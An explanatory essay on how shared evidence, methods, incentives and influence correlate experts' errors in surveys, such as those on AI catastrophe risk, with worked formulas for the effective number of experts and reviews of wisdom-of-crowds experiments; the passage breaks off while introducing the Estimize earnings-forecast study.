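# Keeping expert judgements independent when experts read each other's public statements

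## What independence means in a survey of experts

A survey of experts combines their judgements into a single figure, usually because nobody can yet measure the thing itself. A judgement here means one expert's answer to one survey question, which may be a probability, a date or a quantity. The average judgement is the mean or median of the panel's answers, and it is usually more accurate than a typical expert's answer. Most of this advantage depends on the experts making different mistakes, but experts who work in the same field and read each other's statements often make the same ones.

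Suppose a hundred AI researchers each estimate the probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and their median is 10%. Eighty of them have read the same five published estimates, and most of those eighty started from one of the five and adjusted it slightly. If the five estimates are too high, the median is probably too high as well, and surveying another hundred researchers with the same reading habits would do little to correct it. The same 10% would deserve much more trust if the hundred had worked from different evidence and reasoned in different ways. The organiser cannot tell from the median which is the case.

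### Why an average can beat its members

The usual illustration is a weight-judging competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. Competitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. In *Vox Populi*, the statistician Francis Galton (1907) analysed 787 cards after discarding 13 as defective or illegible. The median guess was 1,207 lb and the dressed weight was 1,198 lb, so the median was 0.8% too high. Individual competitors did much worse, with half of the guesses below 1,162 lb or above 1,236 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found errors in the published figures. The median was 1,208 lb and the dressed weight was 1,197 lb, so the median was 11 lb too high. The mean guess was 1,197 lb, the same as the dressed weight.

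Some competitors guessed too high and others too low, and their misses largely offset one another in the average. Averaging cancels only the part of an error that differs from person to person. If four judges miss by +40, −30, +20 and −30 lb, their average error is zero. If all four had instead learned the trade on a breed that yields less meat for its size, and so each guessed 50 lb lower, their misses would be −10, −80, −30 and −80 lb, and the average would be 50 lb too low. The average of four hundred judges with the same training would still be 50 lb too low. This is why *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) states that a mean becomes more accurate as the group grows if the members' beliefs are both independent and centred on the truth.

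A bias is an error in the same direction on question after question. Experts can also share an error without a lasting bias, for example if they all answer too high on one question and too low on the next. The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly two experts' errors move together, where 0 means not at all and 1 means completely. In a one-question survey, nobody can tell a lasting bias from an error the panel happens to share on that question, and averaging the answers removes neither.

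In betting on American football, a point spread gives the weaker team a head start, set so that favourites and underdogs are about equally likely to win the bet. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which thousands of people in a fantasy football league still picked the favourite in over 90% of games. Because the players tended to make the same mistake, adding more of them would not have corrected the group's judgement.

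Their own experiment showed a smaller benefit from averaging than the ox example suggests. Nearly 2,000 people answered questions from a pool of 1,000, spread over 50 subjects. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for the rest. On a typical question, it was more accurate than about 65% of individual answers. Over a whole subject of 20 questions, the crowd ranked higher, at about the 85th percentile, because it did badly less often than even the best individuals.

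The choice of average matters too. Dietrich and List (2026) observe in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that a few cards reading zero or a million pounds would have left Galton's median unchanged, but they would have shifted the mean. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, describe a laboratory study in which 144 students in Zurich estimated geographical facts and crime statistics. Most answers were bunched at the low end and a few were very large. The plain mean was closer to the truth than the students' first estimates in only 21.3% of cases. Averaging the logarithms of the answers, which gives less weight to the largest ones, raised the figure to 77.1%. The students made those first estimates alone, so social influence cannot explain the plain mean's poor performance.

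### Surowiecki's four conditions

The journalist James Surowiecki, in *The Wisdom of Crowds*, names four conditions under which a group is likely to judge well:

- **Diversity:** each member has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of facts that everyone knows.
- **Independence:** the people around a member do not determine that member's opinion.
- **Decentralisation:** members can specialise and draw on local knowledge.
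- **Aggregation:** some mechanism turns the separate judgements into a collective one.

His closest example to a survey of experts is the search for the US submarine *Scorpion*, which disappeared in the North Atlantic in May 1968. A naval officer, John Craven, wrote out several scenarios for what had happened and asked mathematicians, submarine specialists and salvage men how likely each one was. Each man gave his own guess without conferring, and Craven combined the guesses using Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new information. Five months after the disappearance, a navy ship found the wreck 220 yards from the location given by the combined estimate. The search illustrates the conditions in practice: people with different knowledge, separate answers and a rule for combining them. Because it is a single success chosen for a popular book, it doesn't show how often the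 method works.

Surowiecki values independence because it keeps people's mistakes from becoming correlated and because independent people are more likely to bring new information. His further claim, that biased and irrational people do the group no harm so long as they are independent, is too strong. It is roughly right when some people are biased upwards and others downwards. But a panel of strangers who all lean upwards is independent in his sense, and its average is as biased as they are. Surowiecki himself says, a few lines earlier, that individual errors are harmless only when they do not systematically point the same way, and keeping people apart does not ensure this.

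### Uninfluenced answers and independent errors

The word "independent" causes confusion because it is used for two properties. An answer is uninfluenced if the expert gave it without knowing what the other experts answered. Errors, the differences between the experts' answers and the truth, are independent if learning that one expert's answer is too high gives no clue about the error in another's.

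Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Independent Opinions?* (2013) draws the same distinction between causal and probabilistic dependence. In its courtroom example, jurors who never speak to or influence one another can still make the same mistake, because on sunny days each sees more good in the defendant and leans towards acquittal. If one juror thinks the defendant is innocent, it is more likely that the sun is shining, and so more likely that the next juror also thinks the defendant is innocent, whatever the defendant did.

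Agreement alone does not reveal such a problem, because competent jurors tend to agree when they respond to the same facts. Nobody would want a jury whose opinions had no connection with one another. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the classical result on majority votes, therefore uses a narrower kind of independence in its usual modern form. If jurors are independent in this sense and more often right than wrong, the chance of a correct majority rises towards certainty as the jury grows. Independence here means that once the truth is fixed, one juror's opinion carries no further information about another's, a condition that the sunshine violates.

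Dietrich and Spiekermann's remedy is to hold fixed everything that acts on more than one juror, including the weather and the evidence. Opinions are then independent as long as no juror affects another, which a survey organiser can arrange. But they warn that this form of independence does not easily support the claim that crowds are wise. With the common causes held fixed, a very large jury settles on the verdict that the weather and the evidence jointly favour, and if that verdict is wrong, adding jurors makes the jury more likely to reach it.

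A survey's procedure can only partly protect the independence of experts' answers. An organiser can keep each expert from seeing the panel's answers until everyone has replied, which removes one source of correlated errors. Other sources remain, and an expert's answer may still be influenced by a number they read last year.

Experts can discuss a question and still disagree. Two researchers might spend an afternoon going through every argument either of them knows and end with estimates of 5% and 40%, because they still disagree about how far a past trend will continue. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) contains a formal model of deliberation in which discussion can stop while dissenters remain, because none of them has new evidence to disclose. The two researchers have influenced each other's answers, but their errors may still be less alike than those of two strangers who relied on the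 same report.

### Where error correlation comes from

Shared evidence is the most innocent source of correlated errors and perhaps the hardest to avoid. If a hundred researchers extrapolate from the same chart of AI progress and it is misleading, it misleads all of them. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) makes this point about a standard model of voting, in which the majority sides with the most widely available signal. On actual questions, that signal may be wrong. Withholding good evidence from experts to keep their errors independent would be foolish, because each would then judge worse. Additional members mainly give a panel private evidence, meaning information or reasoning that only one expert holds.

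People with different evidence can still process it in the same way. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) lists similar cognitive heuristics, or mental shortcuts, among the reasons judgements depend on one another. Galton suspected something similar at Plymouth, where the guesses spread further below the median than above it. He thought this might be partly because the competitors used only a few methods or formulas. Members of a profession can also pass on shortcuts as good sense. Surowiecki reports a study by the economist David Romer of three seasons of American professional football, which identified 1,100 first-quarter plays where the team would have done better to keep the ball and try to advance. The teams kicked it away or at the goal 992 times. Coaches are experts with strong reasons to win, but nearly all of them erred in the same direction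 on this question.

Incentives can push people toward the same errors even when their evidence and methods differ. Surowiecki gives the example of fund managers. Investors cannot easily judge a manager's skill from a few quarters of results, so they compare the manager's strategy with those of other managers, and a manager who wants to keep the job has reason to hold what the others hold. Incentives can also align errors without imitation. Experts whose funding depends on a problem looking serious all have reason to rate it as serious, even if they never communicate, while experts whose employers would prefer it to look manageable have reason to rate it as less serious.

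When people speak of lost independence, they usually have influence in mind as the source. Herding means moving one's answer towards the answers of others. The eighty researchers who started from five published numbers were herding, which was perhaps sensible for them but harms a panel. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that if most people simply follow one opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than that leader. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) recounts a more general result from 1989, that a single highly influential source can limit a group's accuracy however many people join. Influence reaches a survey through the panel's answers, if experts can see them, and through whatever the experts read and heard beforehand. Organisers can hide the panel's answers, but they can only ask about the earlier influences.

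### Why AI risk is a hard case

The crowd at Plymouth is famous as a crowd of ordinary people, but it probably had more relevant experience than that suggests. In *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, Perry-Coste (1907) replied to Galton that most entrants in such competitions were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and had to estimate the meat on a living animal as part of their business. A butcher who misjudges an animal finds out when he weighs the meat, so over the years he can correct a bad habit. An observer with his and his neighbour's past guesses could also measure how closely their errors are correlated.

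Experts on AI catastrophe get almost no such correction. The worst events that surveys ask about have not happened, and some would leave nobody to score the answers. It is also unclear how to define the error of a probability when the event happens once or never. For their forecasting questions, Simoiu and colleagues counted 100% as correct if the event occurred and 0% if it did not, which requires waiting for the outcome. Dietrich and Spiekermann also allow a judgement to be compared with the objectively right or rational probability, but concede that this is more controversial. Either way, an organiser has few past outcomes from which to estimate ρ and cannot quickly tell a well-founded consensus from a shared mistake. Shorter-range questions about AI do resolve, but an expert's record of predicting next year's benchmark scores is uncertain evidence about their judgement of extinction risk.

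The field is also small given how much weight people put on its opinions. Many of the people best qualified to answer have worked together or read the same authors, and they argue in public, often giving probabilities. A larger sample reduces the effect of these shared influences only if the additional respondents reason for themselves. A machine-learning researcher who has never thought about catastrophe and looks up a well-known estimate before answering adds very little information.

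Anyone planning a survey under these conditions does best to start by estimating the effective number of experts, which is the number with independent errors whose average would be as accurate as the panel's. The organiser can calculate it from a rough value for the error correlation, and for a panel of a hundred it can be far smaller than a hundred. The organiser then decides what the experts may see and when, and writes questions that ask what they have read as well as what they think. The organiser collects the answers before anyone compares them, lets the experts compare and revise if the plan allows it, and checks the results for signs of dependence. Combining the answers into an average judgement comes last, because the right way to combine them depends partly on the results of that check.

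## Working out how much accuracy dependence costs

For questions with a numerical answer, a little algebra converts an assumed correlation between experts' errors into an expected error for the panel's mean. Errors here are in percentage points, as in a survey asking what share of a benchmark's problems the best AI system will solve next year.

### How disagreement enters the error

Suppose three experts answer that question with 20%, 35% and 50%, and the true figure turns out to be 30%. They miss by −10, +5 and +20 points, so their squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, with a mean of 175. Their mean answer, 35%, misses by 5 points, a squared error of 25. The difference between 175 and 25 is 150, which is exactly the variance of the answers, meaning their mean squared distance from 35%. The same relation holds for any set of numerical answers:

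squared error of the average = mean squared individual error − variance of the answers

To prove this, we can write each expert's error as the difference between their answer and the panel's mean, plus the difference between that mean and the truth. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross terms cancel across the panel because differences from a mean add up to zero.

A variance cannot be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the individual answers. But disagreement alone doesn't make the mean more accurate. If the two outer experts had answered 5% and 65%, the variance would have been 600 instead of 150, and the mean squared individual error would have been 625 instead of 175. The mean would still have missed by 5 points, as it would have if the three had answered 34%, 35% and 36%. Recruiting people who make wilder guesses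 increases both the variance and the individual errors. More variance helps only if the mean squared individual error rises by less, for example because the new experts have good evidence that the others lack.

Before the outcome is known, the organiser can see only the variance and cannot work out the other two quantities from it. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert panels on questions with known true values and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

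### The error of an average of correlated experts

Take n equally good experts whose errors average zero over many questions and have standard deviation σ. Every pair of experts has the same error correlation, ρ. The variance of the average's error is the sum of all the experts' error variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n−1) covariances of ρσ², which gives:

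variance of the average's error = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

When ρ is positive, each expert's error behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and a personal part with variance (1−ρ)σ². Averaging the experts' judgements reduces only the personal part.

With m independent experts, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts:

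effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

As n grows, the effective number of experts approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. Suppose 50 experts each have a typical error of 20 points. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 2.8 points. If ρ is 0.3, the standard error is 11.2 points and the effective number is 3.2. Adding another 50 similar experts would reduce the standard error only to 11.1 points, and the effective number would stay below 3.4 however many the organiser added.

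| Error correlation ρ | Standard error, 50 experts (σ = 20) | Effective number, 50 experts | Effective number, 500 experts | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 50 | 500 | none |
| 0.05 | 5.3 | 14.5 | 19.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 11.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 15.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 17.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The effective number comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They focused on errors that follow a joint normal distribution, and called the upper bounds on the precision of dependent sources "remarkably low". In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), Morrison and Schmittlein also called it surprising that an additional correlated expert usually contributes so little.

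The usual standard error leaves out the error that experts share. An organiser typically divides the standard deviation of the answers by the square root of n, but the shared error moves every answer by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the standard deviation. With 50 experts, σ = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the answers would have a standard deviation of about 16.7 points, and the organiser would report a standard error of 2.4 when the true figure is 11.2. The reported figure even gets smaller as ρ rises. It measures how much the average would change if the organiser drew another 50 experts from the same field, not how far the field is from the truth. Using the median doesn't help, because an error that shifts every answer by 10 points also shifts the median by 10 points.

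### What values of ρ are realistic

Economic forecasting offers some of the best evidence, because its outcomes arrive every quarter. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023, which averaged 38 participants over that period. They estimated ρ at 0.80 to 0.84 for forecasts of economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead participants were forecasting. At 0.80, 38 forecasters are worth 1.2 independent ones. The correlation is high for growth partly because recessions tend to surprise the whole panel, so most members overestimate growth at the same time.

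Diebold and colleagues found that, for the nearest quarter they studied, averaging five growth forecasts reduced the squared error by 16% compared with a single forecast, while averaging fifteen reduced it by 18.5%. For inflation, the reductions were 34% and 39%. They conclude that the survey might need fewer respondents, but caution that their figures describe the average group of five, and a particular group can do much better or worse. A larger panel therefore still protects an organiser against an unlucky selection.

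The formula can still be used when experts differ in skill and some pairs are more alike than others, as is true of real experts. Diebold and colleagues prove that, if errors average zero, the same expression gives the mean squared error averaged over all possible panels of a given size. The organiser replaces σ² with the average error variance and ρ with the average covariance divided by that variance.

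Experts' errors may be less correlated in other fields. Cooke found only modest dependence between experts in how close their median forecasts came to the truth. He also found that percentage errors had very fat tails, so a few enormous misses dominated the averages and made them unstable. Adding experts made percentage errors worse but improved a measure of statistical accuracy. σ may therefore not be stable when an organiser asks for dates or dollar amounts, where one answer can be a thousand times another.

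Published correlations between experts are easy to misuse in the formula, because they may describe the experts' estimates rather than their errors. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects figures of 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasting and 0.76 to 0.79 for medicine. In one of its examples, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. All of these figures are correlations between estimates. The estimates of two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1 even though neither made any errors, so an organiser who used such a figure as ρ could badly understate the value of a competent panel.

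Nobody can yet measure ρ for judgements about AI catastrophe, so it makes sense to try several values. A panel of 100 experts has an effective number of 9.2 if ρ is 0.1 and 1.7 if ρ is 0.6. Both numbers are so small that the organiser would, for most purposes, do better to look for less correlated experts than for more experts.

How much accuracy to give up for lower correlation depends on the size of the panel. For example, specialists might have a typical error of 15 points and ρ = 0.5, and outsiders a typical error of 25 points and ρ = 0.1. A panel of three specialists then has an error of 12.2 points, against 15.8 for three outsiders. The panels are equally accurate at nine members, and beyond nine the outsiders are more accurate. In very large panels, the errors are 10.6 points for specialists and 7.9 for outsiders. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* reaches the same conclusion for mixed groups: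 the most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority when the group is small, and the type whose members' errors vary together least should dominate when it is large.

Dependence also changes how an organiser should combine probabilities. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, used log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't. In his model, n interchangeable experts are n/(1+(n−1)ρ) times as informative as one, the same expression as before. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before any expert is consulted, and two well-calibrated experts answer 70% and 80%. If their errors are independent, Kahn's formula gives 90%, because each expert has found a separate reason to expect the event. If ρ is 0.95, it gives 76%, close to a plain average. The answers alone may not be enough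 to combine them well. Babichenko and Garber (2018), in *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments*, give an example in which two experts with partly shared evidence both answer 50%, though their combined evidence supports either 25% or 75%.

### When every expert reads the same public estimate

Suppose 100 experts make estimates with a typical error of 20 points, and their errors are unbiased and independent. A well-known researcher outside the panel has published an estimate with a typical error of 10 points, also unbiased and independent of theirs. Before answering, each expert moves their estimate halfway to the published one.

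Each expert's new error is half their own error plus half the leader's. Its variance is 400/4 + 100/4 = 125, so the typical individual error falls from 20 points to 11.2. In the average, the experts' own errors largely cancel but the leader's error does not. Before the experts read the estimate, the variance of the average's error was 400/100 = 4, a typical error of 2 points. Afterwards it is 4/4 + 100/4 = 26, so the average's typical error more than doubles to 5.1 points even though each expert has become more accurate.

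The earlier formulas give the same result. Each expert's error now has a variance of 125, and any two experts' errors have a covariance of 25, so ρ is 0.2 and the effective number of experts has fallen from 100 to 4.8. In the error-minus-variance identity, the mean squared individual error falls by 275 but the expected variance of the answers falls by 297, so the squared error of the average rises by 22. The answers are also half as spread out, so anyone reading the results would see a stronger consensus.

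If the leader's typical error is L, following the leader makes the panel's average more accurate only when 1 + L²/4 is less than 4, so L must be below √12, or about 3.5 points. The leader has to be nearly six times as accurate as a typical panel member, because the alternative is the average of all 100 members' independent judgements.

An expert who wants to be right still has good reason to follow the leader. An individual expert does best by moving 80% of the way to the leader's estimate, which reduces the expert's error to 8.9 points. If all 100 experts do so, the error of their average rises to 8.0 points, four times what it would have been if nobody had read the estimate. Users of Estimize, a website for forecasting company earnings, faced this conflict between individual and group accuracy in practice.

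The organiser can use the leader's information without the experts herding. If every expert moves halfway to the leader's figure, the panel's mean ends up halfway between that figure and the mean of their original answers. An organiser who has the original answers can calculate the same number, and can also choose a better weight for the leader's figure. The best weight in this example is 1/26, or about 4%. The organiser can no longer choose the weight once the experts have mixed the leader's figure into their answers in unknown proportions.

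A shared bias can reverse the result. Suppose all 100 experts lean 10 points too high and the leader is unbiased. Without the leader's estimate, the experts' average has a typical error of √(100 + 4) = 10.2 points. If they each move halfway toward the leader's estimate, the bias falls to 5 points and the typical error to √(25 + 26) = 7.1 points. With these numbers, following an unbiased leader improves the average whenever the panel's bias exceeds about 5.4 points. If the leader shares the panel's 10-point bias, following the leader raises the error from 10.2 to 11.2 points.

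The case for letting experts follow a leader therefore depends on the leader not sharing the panel's bias. A leader with new evidence or a different method may not share it, but this is less likely if the leader trained many of the panel's members or works from the same assumptions.

### Yes/no questions

Some survey questions offer only yes or no, and a headline such as "most experts expect this" counts the answers as votes. Condorcet's jury theorem is about votes of this kind. Suppose three voters are each right with probability 0.6 and their votes are independent once the truth is fixed. The majority is then right with probability 0.648, which is the sum of 0.216 (all three are right) and 0.432 (exactly two are right). With 101 such voters the probability is about 0.98. If each voter is only slightly better than chance, a reliable majority takes many more voters. With 101 voters who are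 each right with probability 0.51, the majority is right only about 58% of the time.

Dependence can do more damage to a vote than to a mean. Suppose three experts answer ten questions. All three are right on four questions, and only one is right on each of the other six, with each expert being that one twice. Each expert answers six questions correctly, but the majority answers only four correctly, even though the correlation between any two experts' results is only about 0.17. A mean of numerical answers cannot do worse than the experts do on average in this way, because its squared error never exceeds the average squared error of the individual answers.

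In 1992, the political scientist Krishna Ladha relaxed the independence condition in Condorcet's jury theorem. He showed that a majority vote can still be more accurate than the average voter when votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation is low enough. This makes the theorem usable for real groups, but applying it requires a rough estimate of the correlation.

Another approach is to model the source of the correlation. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that in many expert panels a shared body of evidence is a common cause of the votes. Suppose the evidence points the right way on 80% of questions, and each expert reads its direction correctly 70% of the time. A single expert is then right on 62% of questions (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), including those where the expert misreads misleading evidence. A majority of 101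 experts almost always reads the evidence correctly, so it is right on about 80% of questions. Someone who assumed that the experts were independent and each 62% accurate would expect the majority to be right about 99% of the time.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann see a tension between Condorcet's two conditions, independence and competence. In the example, as in their sunny courtroom, holding the evidence fixed makes the votes independent, but each expert is then wrong 70% of the time when the evidence misleads. Across all questions, each expert is usually right, but the votes are not independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups is an artefact of unjustified assumptions, but they defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable. In the example, accuracy rises from 62% for one expert to 67% for three and 80% for 101, and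 then stops rising.

### When influence runs in every direction

In the earlier example, the leader never listened to the panel, and the experts adjusted their answers only once. But researchers in a real field read and answer each other for years. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when a large group that communicates this way still ends up close to the truth.

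In Golub and Jackson's model, everyone starts with an independent, unbiased estimate. In each round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates they pay attention to, which can include their own. If the network is suitably connected, everyone's estimate converges to the same number, a weighted average of the starting estimates. A person's weight in that final number is their influence, and the influences add up to 1. People have more influence when others pay attention to them, especially when those others are influential. Golub and Jackson prove that the final estimate converges to the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence shrinks to zero.

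The reason is the same as in the leader example. If the starting estimates all have variance σ², the variance of the final estimate is σ² multiplied by the sum of the squared influences. If all n experts have equal influence, this is σ²/n, so repeated discussion makes the final estimate no less accurate than a simple average of the starting estimates. If one person keeps an influence of 0.2, the variance cannot fall below 0.04σ², and the effective number of experts cannot exceed 25 however large the group becomes.

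A leader who listens to everyone can still have too much influence. Suppose one author reads all the others, the others read only that author, and everyone gives equal weight to their own estimate and each one they read. The author's influence is about one third whether the field has a hundred members or a million, so the effective number cannot exceed about nine. More generally, when attention is mutual and everyone weights their contacts equally, a person's influence is proportional to their number of contacts. The group then converges to the truth only if the best-connected person's share of all contacts shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

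A small group can have the same effect as a single person. Golub and Jackson show that estimates fail to converge on the truth when a group of limited size keeps at least a fixed share of everyone else's attention, directly or through intermediaries, however large the society becomes. A few people whose estimates of AI risk are widely read could form such a group. How quickly people reach agreement is not necessarily related to whether they agree on the right answer.

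Golub and Jackson's model assumes that everybody starts with an estimate. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2016) considers networks in which many people start with no view. Such a network may use only a fraction of the available information, even if it would have combined all of it in Golub and Jackson's model. The weight of an initial estimate depends on how many people form their first view from it, with better-connected people counting for more. Many of the machine-learning researchers in a survey may never have thought about extinction risk, so an estimate could gain a large weight just by reaching them before any other.

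## Deciding whether experts may see each other's answers

In the example of the well-known leader, reading one good estimate made every expert more accurate but made their average less accurate. In experiments, too, people who see each other's answers usually become more accurate individually. The average of their answers got worse on a website for forecasting company earnings, improved in some laboratory groups and barely changed in others.

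### Guessing facts in the laboratory

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), the 144 Zurich students whose first guesses had such an inaccurate plain mean also had four chances to revise each guess. They sat in separate cubicles, in groups of twelve, and answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Between rounds, they saw the group's mean answer on two questions, every member's answers on two others, and nothing on the remaining two. The experimenters paid for each answer within 40% of the truth, and paid more for closer ones, so students gained nothing from agreement itself.

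Lorenz and colleagues describe three effects of seeing other people's answers. First, the answers moved closer together, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. Second, the truth lay closer to the edge of the group's range. They scored each group from 6, when the truth lay between the two middle answers, down to 0, when it lay outside all twelve. Groups that saw each other's answers scored about one point lower than those that did not, because when answers converge around a wrong middle value, fewer of them lie beyond the truth. Third, students who saw other answers gained more confidence between their first and last answers than students who saw none, although their groups' averages had hardly improved.

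The students learned something from each other even as their answers became less diverse. By the error-minus-variance identity, if answers become less varied while the error of their average stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen. But the group's average improved little, and anyone who saw only the final answers would have overestimated how much the group knew.

Critics objected to the way Lorenz and colleagues measured accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues used the logarithms of the answers because many students were wrong by a factor of ten or more. They concede in a footnote that even on this measure, the error of the average fell slightly under social influence, especially when students saw the group's mean. They attribute this to their choice of questions. A few enormous guesses made the mean much too high, while most guesses were too low, so seeing the mean led students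 to raise their guesses towards the true figure. On the murder question, the mean of the first guesses was 838 and the median was 170, while the true figure was 198.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, reanalysed the Zurich data using the plain distance between each answer and the truth, and tests that compare each student's later answers with their earlier ones. On this analysis, seeing other answers helped. When they applied the logarithmic measure to an experiment of their own, the conclusions were virtually the same as those it had given for the Zurich data. The two teams therefore disagree mainly about how to score an answer.

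In the experiment by Gürçay and colleagues, participants also discussed the questions. Undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania answered 16 questions on subjects such as the US divorce rate, with 92 to 96 students in each of three conditions. In one condition, they worked alone and answered twice. In the other two, they answered alone, saw a table of the first answers from their group of eight to ten, and discussed the question for 90 seconds in an online chat before answering again. Students who worked alone did not improve significantly on any question, while those who discussed the questions improved on 12 of the 16. Among students paid for their own accuracy, the median error on the height of the world's tallest building fell from 1,723 feet to 1,148.

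In this experiment, discussion did not consistently raise confidence. Paying members for the accuracy of the group's median rather than for their own also made no consistent difference. Gürçay and colleagues conclude that the benefits of sharing information outweighed the harm from more correlated errors. But their main tests compare the errors of individual members, which tend to fall whenever answers converge, even if the average stays the same, so the tests don't show how much the groups' averages improved. The tests also cannot separate the effect of the discussion from that of the table, because the students had both.

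### Even networks and central figures

The Zurich groups may have been too small to show an improvement in the average. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran simulations based on the Zurich data. They estimated that groups of 12 gave less than a 50% chance of detecting the kind of improvement found in their own study, while groups of 40 gave a chance above 80%.

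Their own participants, recruited online, estimated things like the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph wearing hats. Each participant answered alone and then revised twice after seeing the mean answer of the people they were connected to. In 13 groups of 40, everyone was connected to four others. In another 13, one person was connected to all 39 others, who had no other connections. Participants in eight more groups could also revise twice but saw nobody's answers.

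In the evenly connected groups, the error of the mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62, in units of the standard deviation of the first answers. In the groups that saw no one else's answers, it fell only from 0.69 to 0.68. Individual errors in the evenly connected groups fell by more, from 0.99 to 0.76, and the spread of the answers dropped from 0.96 to 0.55.

In Golub and Jackson's model, people with equal influence converge on the mean of their first answers, so the mean stays the same. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the mean improved because participants who were further from the truth made larger revisions. This pattern held after Becker and colleagues allowed for how far each participant's answer was from the neighbours' mean. The correlation between error and size of revision was a modest 0.25, but it was enough to give the more accurate participants extra weight. Gürçay and colleagues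 saw the same pattern, which could also benefit a group, in their discussion groups, where the least accurate members changed their answers more than the others on all 16 questions.

In the groups with a central figure, the outcome depended mostly on that person's first answer. When that answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, the error of the mean fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. The two cases were about equally common, and the changes that Becker and colleagues list for all 57 estimates by these groups average out to a small improvement of about 0.05. However, the results were much less predictable than in the evenly connected groups. On single questions, the change in error ranged from a fall of 0.80 to a rise of 0.57 in groups with a central figure, compared with a fall of 0.41 to a rise of 0.17 in the evenly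 connected groups.

Becker and colleagues assigned the central position at random, whereas in real fields prominence usually goes to people with good reputations. Favouring reputable people helps only if reputation predicts accuracy on the question being asked. In the experiment, participants' accuracy on one type of question barely predicted their accuracy on another, with average correlations of 0.04 for counts and 0.03 for percentages. Expertise in a single subject is probably more consistent than skill at counting sweets and judging photographs, but this still needs to be verified.

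### When a few answers are very large

Whether influence improves an average also depends on the answers people start with. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) modelled a group whose final estimate is a mixture of its original mean and the first answer of one influential member, chosen at random. The extra weight on that member usually makes the estimate worse when the first answers are fairly symmetrical, but often makes it better when a few of them are very large.

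Suppose the truth is 100, nine people answer 100 and the tenth answers 10,000. Their mean is 1,090. Now suppose one person, equally likely to be any of the ten, has a third of the influence, and the original mean has the other two thirds. There is a nine in ten chance that this person answered 100, which lowers the estimate to 760, and a one in ten chance that they answered 10,000, which raises it to 4,060. Influence therefore makes an improvement likely in this example, but the expected error is 990 with or without it. Almaatouq and colleagues mainly count how often a network with concentrated influence outperforms one with even influence, and they note that other ways of scoring errors may suit other uses.

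To test the model, Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. For each question, they measured how much better a skewed distribution with a long upper tail fitted the first answers than a bell curve did. The better the skewed distribution fitted, the more likely a group was to improve after its members interacted. When a few members held most of the influence, errors tended to be smaller on questions with skewed answers and larger on those with symmetrical answers. This helps explain why earlier experiments gave conflicting results. However, they studied only quantities that cannot be negative, and judged each group by the simple mean of its answers.

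When experts estimate dates, costs or quantities of computing power, the organiser can expect some very large answers. The organiser can limit their effect by taking the median or averaging the logarithms of all the answers, so they are a weak reason to let experts influence each other. In the example with ten people, the median is exactly right before anyone sees anyone else's answer.

### Forecasting company earnings

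Estimize, the earnings website, is a better comparison with an expert survey, because its users forecast real events and some may know things that others do not. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) studied 2,516 users and 2,147 quarterly earnings releases that each had at least ten forecasts, between March 2012 and March 2015. About a third of the users worked in finance, and many of the others were students or worked in information technology. Some may have been employees or customers of the companies. Users earned points when their forecast of earnings per share was more accurate than the average forecast of Wall Street analysts, and lost points when it was less accurate.

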